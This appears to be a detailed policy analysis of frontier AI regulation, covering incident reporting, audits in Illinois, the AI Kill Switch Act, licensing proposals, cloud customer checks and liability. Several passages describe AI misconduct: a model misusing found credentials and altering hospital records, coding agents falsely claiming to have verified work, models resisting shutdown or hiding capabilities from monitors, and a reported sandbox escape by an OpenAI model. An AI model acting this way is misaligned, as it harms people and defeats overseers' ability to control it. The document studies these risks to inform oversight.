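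A signatory of the European code would probably have to report to the AI Office by 6 March because the model carried out a cybersecurity breach. The company could still dispute whether the breach was serious.

Suppose instead that the credentials belonged to a hospital, the model altered its records, and a patient received the wrong drug and fell ill. The event is then a loss of control causing bodily injury, so all three states require a report. If other patients are still in danger, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The model's behaviour and the weakness in the test network are much the same in both cases, but whether American officials learn of the incident may depend on whose credentials the model found.

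### Why the duty survived

Incident reporting outlasted the audits and the bans on release. Both Hochul's opening offer and the legislature's bill included it, and the Chinese scholars' drafts and Brazil's bill contain versions of it. The duty puts little burden on companies. A developer files nothing unless it has an incident, then writes a few sentences, and it does not need an official's approval to release a product. Reporting was hardly in dispute in the letters the Assembly committee printed from both sides of the SB 53 debate. Anthropic's letter of support just listed it among the bill's contents. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, but they asked for flexibility rather than removal of the clause.

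The reason for narrowing the definition is less clear. Committee staff did not identify which opponents of the bill, if any, had asked for this amendment. In their letter on the amended text, the trade groups still called the reporting rules inflexible, so the narrower definition did not win them over. The change may have made the bill easier for Newsom to sign, but the committee's analysis contains no direct evidence of that.

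The narrowing also works against the committee's stated purpose for the system, which was to identify potential harms before they become catastrophes. The experts had recommended reporting as a way to gather evidence, and legislators kept the reporting requirement but removed many of the events that would have supplied that evidence. New York's legislators reached a similar compromise, regaining the tighter reporting deadline in a final act that applies it to California's shorter list of events.

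### The dispute over near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Aviation regulators want to hear about near misses because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. The case for reporting them is at least as strong for frontier AI, because the harms these laws address are so large that nobody should wait for one to happen before learning from it. Several companies also use similar training methods, so a failure at one may soon occur at another.

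Near-miss reports would also help officials interpret an absence of reported injuries. If companies have to report only injuries, a year without reports could mean that safeguards worked, that companies were lucky, or that several companies had the same dangerous failure without injuring anyone.

Companies can reasonably object to the burden of reporting. Developers run a great many tests, many of them intended to make models misbehave, and a coding agent that falsely claims to have checked its work is arguably deceiving its developer. A rule that covered every such case could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. The July 2025 wording on deception was open to this objection, since it exempted only tests meant to provoke the behaviour and set no minimum level of danger. The objection is weak against reporting stolen weights, since such thefts should be rare and a company would investigate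 them anyway.

Confidentiality is the other concern, because a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help an attacker repeat the method. The trade groups warned that criminals or foreign governments might break into the emergency office's files, and quoted the expert report's advice to tell those who can fix a vulnerability before disclosing it more widely. They were discussing the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send the state, but the warning applies to incident reports too. All three states exempt the summaries and incident reports from public records requests. However, their instructions to limit staff access cover only reports related to internal use, so reports of incidents involving released models have weaker protection in the text of the law.

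Aviation uses incentives to address companies' and pilots' reluctance to report. For example, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. None of the three state laws includes a comparable incentive. Without one, a duty to report near misses would require companies to give evidence of their own failures to a government that could sue them.

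Existing duties already bring some near misses to officials' attention. A large developer that reassessed a model after the credential theft might have to include the result in its regular summary of internal risks. The European code explicitly covers near misses. If one materially undermines a signatory's case that a model's risks are acceptable, the signatory may have to revise its report on the model and send the AI Office the new version. Employees can also warn the authorities, with some legal protection.

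### Reports and enforcement by late 2026

Of the three states, only California had a reporting duty in force in 2026, because the New York and Illinois acts do not take effect until January 2027.

From 1 January 2027, California law requires an annual summary of the incidents the state has reviewed. Until the first summary, the state does not have to disclose even how many it reviewed in 2026. The emergency office will send the summary to the legislature and the governor in anonymised, combined form. New York's first summary follows in 2028, and Illinois's is due by January 2029. The laws cover so few large developers that a summary describing two incidents in any detail could identify the companies involved. Officials must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, so the early summaries may contain little beyond totals.

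In August 2026, the European Commission gained enforcement powers that include demanding information, accessing a model and ordering a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A company may therefore have reported an incident in California without the public knowing. A penalty for failing to report would be much harder to keep secret, because the attorney general has to seek it in a civil lawsuit.

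## Independent audits, removed in California and New York and enacted in Illinois

Frontier AI laws rely heavily on what developers write about themselves in safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. In an independent audit, someone outside the company checks those claims. California and New York considered audit clauses but enacted laws without them. Illinois then enacted an audit clause in July 2026, in a law otherwise much like theirs.

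### Auditing a company and testing a model

In a compliance audit, an outside body checks whether a developer did what the law and its own safety framework require. In an external evaluation, outside specialists test the model itself. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to have a named executive review the results before release. An auditor would look for the test records and the executive's decision. An evaluator would try to get the model to help make a biological weapon. The company could pass the audit with a dangerous model if its framework allowed the release, or fail with a harmless one if the executive never saw the results.

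The Illinois law requires an audit of the developer, and the auditor need not run any tests. Descriptions of the law often confuse this with an audit of the developer's AI models. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* refers to "independent inspections of AI systems", and the headline of DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also refers to audits of models.

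California and New York require neither kind of check. A large developer's framework must only describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "a self-described policy commitment". A company that seldom used third parties could comply by saying so.

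### The clause in California and New York

SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an auditor every year from 2026 to check their compliance with the bill's safety duties. A state agency would have written binding rules for the audits. Newsom vetoed the bill mainly for other reasons, so his veto is weak evidence that he opposed audits.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 did not require the first audits until 2030, but the September amendments still removed them. California's legislators had approved audits on a much faster schedule in 2024.

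Accounts of New York's audit clause differ. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a requirement similar to Illinois's that the legislature passed and then lost in months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, writes that New York required a single audit when a developer became large enough for the law to cover it. Latham & Watkins's comparison of the three enacted laws lists no audit requirement in New York. It establishes what the final act contains, but not exactly when the clause was removed or who asked for the change.

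### Sixteen days in Springfield

Illinois Senate Bill 315 began as a placeholder. Senate President Don Harmon filed it in January 2025 with only technical changes to a predatory lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. The bill then sat idle for more than a year.

Before sponsoring SB 315, Senator Mary Edly-Allen had tried other bills. She filed SB 3312 in February 2026. Its synopsis, in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), covers safety frameworks, incident reports and a public computing cloud, much like SB 53, but does not mention audits. She also sponsored a Senate version of Representative Daniel Didech's House Bill 4705, which added child-protection duties for chatbots. Anthropic supported that stricter bill. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that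 Edly-Allen switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in talks with interested parties. Anthropic and OpenAI had both hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, and took part in the talks.

On 11 May 2026 she filed an amendment that replaced the lending text with a frontier AI law. The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) is almost the same as the one in the final text of California's SB 1047. It lists the same contents for the auditor's report in nearly the same words, including an assessment of the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". New York's early bill may have been the immediate source. People could also have carried the idea between states, since the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, helped shape the Illinois bill.

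*Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, criticized the clause in committee two days later, saying he saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. He was right, because the amendment set no qualifications for auditors and required only that audits follow "best practices". On 19 May, Edly-Allen filed a rewrite that added tests of competence and independence. That week's amendments drew on requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

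Curran voted for the rewrite the next day. The committee approved it 13 to 0, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026), and Curran later became a co-sponsor. This is unusually good evidence of why a clause changed, because Curran raised a specific objection, the new text addressed it within a week, and he then supported the bill. There is no comparable evidence of why California removed audits.

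The full Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and all five votes against came from Republicans. The House approved it 110 to 0 on 27 May, 16 days after the audit clause first appeared in the bill. House members made no changes to the text, so the bill did not have to return to the Senate. Governor JB Pritzker said that evening that he looked forward to signing it, and he signed it on 6 July.

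### What the Illinois clause requires

The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers, and a company that newly qualifies has at least 90 days before it begins. The Illinois General Assembly's enacted text differs from the amendment of 11 May in several ways:

| Term | First version, 11 May | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None stated | "Demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety |
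| Independence | No specific test | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result |
| Findings | Any identified noncompliance | Whether the company substantially complied, and any material deviations with the reasons for them |
| Publication | Redacted report, no deadline | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| State access to the report | Redactions only where federal law requires them | Redactions also for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security |
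| Accepting federal rules instead | Audits not required | Federal rules must require equivalent audits |

The changes made the auditor more credible but gave the company more control over what others learn. Small breaches no longer have to appear in the report, and state officials may see no more than the public does. DLA Piper notes that the act gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy. But the act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests, so the drafters must have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps because a company volunteered them or during a lawsuit. The company must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

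The independence rules also have a gap, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor and no clause requires it to change auditors after a few years. With so few companies to audit, a specialist firm could lose much of its business if one client left. The auditor must at least report its conflicts of interest and how it manages them, along with its methods, the people involved and the kinds of information it reviewed.

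Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require them to read these on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense for model weights or detailed results of weapons tests, but they could also leave an auditor without the records needed to defend a finding that the company disputes.

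The audit has to cover only "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, though Levi and colleagues and Latham & Watkins describe it as a check of compliance with the act. Section 10 contains the duties to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports and send the state summaries of risks from internal use. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the whistleblower protections are in other sections. An auditor would therefore check whether the company followed the incident procedures in its framework, but would not have to check whether it reported incidents to the state on time.

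One duty in Section 10 could take the auditor beyond checking procedures. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. To check compliance, an auditor would have to compare the company's public claims with its test results. That comparison could expose a company that described worrying results as reassuring, though the auditor would still not judge whether the model is safe enough to release.

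The clause on federal rules gives the audit some protection from being replaced, because Illinois can accept a federal incident-reporting regime in place of its own only if that regime also requires independent audits that are at least as strict. Those audits would have to cover both risk assessment and incident reporting, although the state's own audit does not clearly cover incident reporting. Congress could still override the state law outright.

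### What differed in Illinois

California dropped its audit clause even though it gave companies more than four years to prepare, while Illinois gave them less than 18 months from the signing. The extra year in the Illinois rewrite may have reassured some legislators, but the delayed start does not explain why Illinois kept the clause.

Anthropic backed both California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, while OpenAI lobbied against the California bill but testified in favour of the Illinois one. Trade groups opposed both bills. In Illinois, NetChoice, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315, and the American Innovators Network, a start-up group, criticised its audit clause. Supporters in Illinois could point out that two companies facing an audit had accepted it.

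OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, but neither company's statement mentioned audits. OpenAI's statement of 13 May, made while the first version of the clause was before the committee, mentioned safety, transparency, incident reporting and accountability. Anthropic said the bill turned leading companies' voluntary practices into a baseline for everyone. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) quotes its examples, which were safety frameworks, transparent reporting and whistleblower protection. Both companies may have accepted the audit clause to get a law that otherwise matched California's and New York's. OpenAI had told an Illinois committee in April that aligned state laws could help create a national direction.

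Illinois legislators could also build on the two earlier laws, taking definitions and duties that companies had already accepted, which left audits as the main addition to debate. Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programmes to need only modest adjustments for the rest of the act. But opponents used the earlier laws too. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network complained that the audit clause broke the principle of three states following the same framework. Governor Hochul had similarly used California's law to argue for weakening New York's bill. An existing law can therefore serve as a minimum or a maximum for later bills, depending on what the governor and legislative leaders want.

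News about AI probably added urgency in spring 2026. Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, testified that three leading companies had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic had also said that its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public. Didech mentioned Mythos at the signing ceremony, along with a mass shooting he described as AI-inspired and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. These events are reasons to act on AI, but they explain less about why legislators chose audits, and Didech spoke after the vote.

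Other differences may also have mattered. No leading frontier developer has its headquarters in Illinois, so companies had less local influence there than in California. The bill moved quickly, so opponents had little time to organise after seeing the text. Pritzker supported it as soon as it passed, whereas Newsom had vetoed one bill and Hochul had insisted on rewriting another.

All these conditions changed together, so comparing the three states cannot isolate the decisive one. The states were also not independent trials, because Illinois legislators and companies had watched what happened in the other two. A better test would be a state that considered the same clause after the earlier laws had passed but with OpenAI opposed, or one where the companies agreed to the clause but the governor did not. The Illinois result does weaken the general explanation that legislators enact only what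 leading companies already do. That explanation fits the framework duty well, but Anthropic's list of existing practices did not include yearly compliance audits.

### No profession and no agreed standards

SB 315 requires audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards". NetChoice (2026) told the House committee that this was impossible because frontier AI safety had no recognised standards, certified auditors or settled methods. It asked legislators to delete the clause, or to commission a study and begin audits only once the necessary expertise existed. TechNet similarly warned that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

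Didech answered that legislators had looked into the market and found small specialist firms and large international accounting firms that could do the work (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Latham & Watkins, however, expect a shortage of auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Cybersecurity auditors might be able to adapt. The competence test allows an auditor to hire the experts it lacks, so an accounting firm and a group of safety specialists could work together.

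The shortage of auditors is also less serious because the law covers few companies. If five to eight developers meet both the computation and revenue tests, as Brookings estimates, Illinois needs only a handful of competent audit teams. The NYU Stern Center argues that the law will create demand for auditors and auditing methods. This is plausible, because few firms would invest in a service that nobody has to buy, but demand alone does not ensure that the first methods will be good.

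The harder problem is that the Illinois act assigns nobody to write audit standards, whereas SB 1047 gave that job to a state agency. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the Illinois emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. Without such guidance, the first auditors will largely decide this for themselves, under contracts with the companies they audit.

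In part of its testimony, NetChoice criticised a ban on releasing models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child safety risk, but neither is in the text of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk did use another term that NetChoice called vague, "meaningful human oversight". But an auditor who only has to check whether a company ran the tests it promised needs fewer agreed standards than one who has to decide whether a risk was unreasonable.

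Kudon also objected to the cost for start-ups with few or no lawyers. The revenue threshold addresses this objection for now, since companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue do not need an audit. He argued that $500 million would soon be a modest sum in a fast-growing industry. If so, legislators could raise the threshold and keep the audits.

### Paper compliance

The more serious criticism comes from people who want stronger audits. Wisor told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework fully, have the auditor confirm it, and still release a risky model. He called the law "a huge step forward" but wanted outsiders to evaluate the risks themselves and judge when a model is ready for release. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2025 federal draft, private auditors would have judged whether safeguards were good enough.

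Vague frameworks make the problem worse. The NYU Stern Center quotes a company's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find that the company had broken it. Audits could encourage such wording, because companies risk failing only on precise promises. Zhu's findings on how developers revise their frameworks give reason to take this risk seriously, although those revisions came before any state audit. The Illinois act does not specifically require auditors to list promises too vague to check. Adding that duty would take little extra work and would show the public which parts of a framework have no practical effect.

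A compliance audit is useful even though it does not challenge how much risk a company accepts, because it can catch a company that skips its tests, overrules its safety staff or publishes a misleading account of its results. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, worried that modest standards like these might become the long-term norm instead of a step towards stronger ones.

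### External testing in Europe and audits elsewhere

The EU Code of Practice comes closer to what Wisor wants, because it has independent evaluators test the model. A company that can't find qualified evaluators is exempt only if it started looking early, and it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

This exception is a practical answer to NetChoice's complaint about a shortage of experts. Illinois has no similar exception, so a developer that could not find a competent auditor by 2028 would still be in breach. However, an exception gives a company that would rather avoid scrutiny less reason to search hard. The European evaluators can discover a dangerous ability that the company missed, but unlike an Illinois auditor, they do not check whether the company followed the rest of its framework.

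Michigan's pending House Bill 4668 would require a yearly outside audit of a developer's compliance with its safety protocol. The bill covers developers based on how much they spend on computation, so it could require an audit of a well-funded company whose revenue is too low for the Illinois duty to apply.

Other governments are considering who should approve the auditors. Virginia's SB 384 directs officials to study a system of independent verification organisations, according to DLA Piper. A bipartisan federal discussion draft would have the government license and oversee such organisations. Licensing would address the objection that anyone can claim to be qualified, though officials would still need standards for granting a licence. California may also return to independent verification under Newsom's order of September 2026.

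## Shutdown, licensing, liability and penalties

If an audit shows that a developer broke its own rules, someone needs the power to act on the finding. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created several strong powers over frontier developers, but state legislators have left nearly all of them out of the laws passed since. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress proposed most of the missing powers again.

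### SB 1047's shutdown duty

Under SB 1047's final text, a developer could not begin training a covered model until it could "promptly enact a full shutdown." A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model and every modified version the developer controlled. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly, so the attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction.

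The best argument for requiring companies to plan for a shutdown is that they cannot improvise one in an emergency. By the time something goes wrong, copies of the model may be running in several data centres, and customers may have built it into medical or industrial software. To plan for a shutdown, a company has to find out where the copies are and what depends on them.

Supporters of open-weight models objected most strongly. Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead Newsom's expert group, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could delete. By then the bill's shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so a company that had published its weights would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers. But this limit also meant that the duty did least about open-weight models, which are the hardest to recall.

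Newsom did not single out the shutdown duty in his message vetoing the bill. SB 53 as enacted contains neither the duty nor the milder disclosure about shutdown that a committee proposed in July 2025. New York and Illinois did not add the duty either, and in his executive order of September 2026 Newsom asked only for recommendations on "kill switches".

### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. The bill would create a duty to be able to shut a model down and give the government the power to order a shutdown.

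The act would cover AI systems developed with computation worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such systems to others through a hosted service or similar means and that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Within 90 days, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a system from answering, cut off its users, suspend a single account, or shut the system down. The department would also have to consider a graduated scheme, in which a company might first slow the system, disable one of its abilities, or switch customers to an earlier version.

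The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these events would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
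- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The kill switch bill from Reps. Lieu and Moran would allow an AI system to be slowed or shut down only after an incident, although three of the four triggers require no death, injury or damage. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), instead describes a power over a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) similarly refers to models that the government deems too dangerous, but danger alone would not be enough under the bill.

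The loss-of-control trigger is very broad. The bill's examples are serious, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its weights without permission. Read literally, however, the trigger also covers a coding agent that takes an unwanted shortcut, because the agent has pursued a goal its operator did not intend. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so the secretary could not reasonably close a major service over a bad piece of code, but the company would still have to report the incident within 15 days. California's law is too narrow, since it requires companies to report a loss of control only if someone is injured or killed.

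A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be denied automatically. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A fast shutdown is sensible if a model is doing damage, but a mistaken order could interrupt a service that hospitals or banks use. The secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order and report to Congress afterwards, but neither requirement would give the company a hearing before the shutdown.

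The bill also handles open-weight models more practically than SB 1047 did. It could cover a large company that sells access to another developer's open model, so officials could order the company to close that service, though copies on private computers would keep running. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not mention stopping a training run.

### The OpenAI incident and the bill's dates

News reports connected the bill to an incident at OpenAI. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), a pre-release model called GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, and hacked a technology start-up. Politico reports that two of OpenAI's most advanced models were involved. Reuters's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) notes that the sponsors announced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

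The incident is unlikely to have prompted the bill. Each page of the bill has a drafting stamp of 13 July, ten days before its introduction and about a week before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Lieu and Moran may have heard about the incident privately, but the drafting began before the news was public. The news probably brought the bill more attention and may have affected the timing of the announcement.

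The act might not have covered the incident. Its definitions exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the model escaped during a security test. An official could argue that the test stopped being red-teaming when the model escaped, because red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment. But the test might still count as "other structured testing", which the act does not define. The revenue test is also ambiguous. It covers a company that earned $500 million from "such technology". If that phrase means all of a company's large systems together, OpenAI would qualify, but if it means the particular model, no unreleased model would ever meet the test, because it has earned nothing.

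The sponsors could fix both problems with a few words. They could end the testing exclusion as soon as a model affects anything outside the test, and count revenue from all of a company's covered systems.

The House had not passed the bill by early December 2026. A Republican senator, John Kennedy, planned his own kill switch bill in September, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that there was no timetable for a vote on his bill or on two other Senate AI bills. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

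### Permission before release

A permit requirement lets officials stop a dangerous model before anyone outside the company can use it, while a shutdown power works after release. The case for permits is strongest with open-weight models, because their release is irreversible, and with models whose abilities a criminal could use within days. Under a permit system, the government makes the first judgment about the risk, which SB 1047 left to the developer. A company that is unsure about the risk has to wait.

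Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licensing in their September 2023 framework. The text from Blumenthal's office would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 to register with an independent oversight body. To obtain a licence, developers would have needed programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' negative list set out more detailed permit systems.

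Hawley and Blumenthal had replaced licensing with a testing programme by the time they introduced a bill in September 2025. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a rigorous safety evaluation programme that developers would have to join before their systems entered interstate or foreign commerce. The stated purpose of U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is to give Congress data and insights for federal oversight. A duty to take part in tests is weaker than a duty to pass them, but it would still delay a release until the developer had joined the programme.

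The frontier AI bills in California, New York and Illinois never contained a permit clause. Opponents of licensing had prevailed before any legislator was willing to introduce a licensing requirement. Their main objections, already raised against the Center for AI Policy's draft, were that licensing is a prior restraint and could shut out newcomers. A permit office also needs enough experts to decide quickly, because a slow office could delay safety improvements along with dangerous models.

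By December 2026 several members of Congress were prepared to propose more. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Approval would rely on independent verification organisations. Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

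Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft, carried by Targeted News Service, on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues report that federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before either internal or public use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Because the draft covers internal use, it could apply to an unreleased model like the one in the OpenAI incident.

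The draft would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The center could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

| Proposal | Who checks the model | Power over the model | Stage in early December 2026 |
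|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody before release | Homeland Security may order a shutdown after an incident | Introduced in July |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary may block a release | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Government may block a dangerous model, but no binding safety standards | Proposed without its original Republican co-lead |

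Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three December proposals, but most of its measures would not start until 18 months after enactment. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. The delay gives the government time to hire the evaluators and write the standards it needs to run the system competently. But after 18 months, models may be quite different from those legislators had in mind.

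The federal proposals' treatment of state law has also changed. The July version of the FRONTIER Act overrode state law in three specific areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A September Senate draft combined an override of state AI laws with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. In the SAFE sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the plan "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

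### Export controls as a form of licensing

While Congress debated these powers, the executive branch used its existing authority over exports. President Trump issued an order in June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could offer again from 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

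In October 2026, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded from these events that the government was in practice operating a licensing system (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). That describes the effect fairly, since a company that has seen a rival's products disappear for 19 days has good reason to ask before releasing its own. But the arrangement lacks what a licensing statute usually provides, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a route of appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

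The episode weakens one objection to a permit law. If companies already need the government's informal consent, the MONITOR Act would add rules to an existing practice. Hashim and colleagues describe the Act as formalising the administration's current approach. A statute could protect companies from arbitrary decisions and let the public see what the government had asked them to fix. It would also stay in force if an administration lost interest.

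But a statute can also limit what officials may do. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates protested. Judging a power to block a model requires comparing it with the powers officials already have, which in late 2026 included the export controls.

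### Customer checks by computing providers

SB 1047 put duties on the companies that rent out computing power as well as on AI developers. It covered clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a customer would reach the 10^26 threshold in:

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity, so the run would take about a month at 40% of that capacity. When a customer bought enough computation to train a covered model, the operator had to verify the customer's identity, record how the customer paid, and assess whether the customer planned to train one. The operator also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using.

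These checks would have recorded large training runs without relying on the developer. The provider could also have stopped a run if the developer refused to or had lost control of its own systems.

Opponents complained that cloud companies would be spying on their customers. The information was mostly what banks already collect, but a cloud company would also have had to judge what its customer was building, which many businesses treat as a secret. A more practical weakness is that several leading developers, including Google, own their data centres and would have been checking themselves. The clause would have worked best on newcomers and foreign customers who rented their chips.

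In January 2024, partly to carry out President Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department proposed a similar measure requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report some large training runs. A federal rule suits the problem better than a state one because customers can easily rent computing power outside California.

The veto kept the clause from becoming law, and SB 53 has no equivalent. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to some cloud companies, but only because they serve finished models to users. It would not require them to ask who was training a new model.

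### Liability for harm

SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue a developer whose violation of the bill had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. Earlier versions allowed penalties before harm in more cases. Wiener announced in August 2024 that he had narrowed the power to penalize developers before harm without eliminating it. The final text would also have prevented developers from using contracts to shift their liability under the bill onto customers.

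This was a fault-based rule, because a developer that met its duties and took reasonable care would not have broken the law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued for strict liability instead in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts already treat blasting with explosives. A victim would not have to identify which precaution the company should have taken. Outsiders can rarely do that when even the developer does not fully understand its model.

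Strict liability alone does not work for the worst cases, because no company could pay for them. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that the developer had risked a much larger one. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of causing $10 million in damage that a court can compensate, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is:

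0.0001 × $10 trillion = $1 billion

Ordinary damages would cost the developer $1 million on average, so it would have little financial reason to prevent the catastrophe. To make the developer expect to pay the other $1 billion, a court would have to add this amount whenever the smaller accident happened:

$1 billion / 0.1 = $10 billion

The calculation shows why the idea appeals to economists and why judges may resist it. Nobody can measure a probability as small as 1 in 10,000 for an event that has never happened, and the award would change tenfold if the true figure were 1 in 100,000. The punitive award here would be 1,000 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that awards above a single-digit multiple will rarely be constitutional. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which could lead insurers to assess the risk before a release, though they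 would have little past data for setting a price.

A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, resembled part of Weil's proposal. It would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the model, but legislators did not pass it that year. The focus on bystanders makes sense because, unlike users, they cannot accept terms of service or stop using the product.

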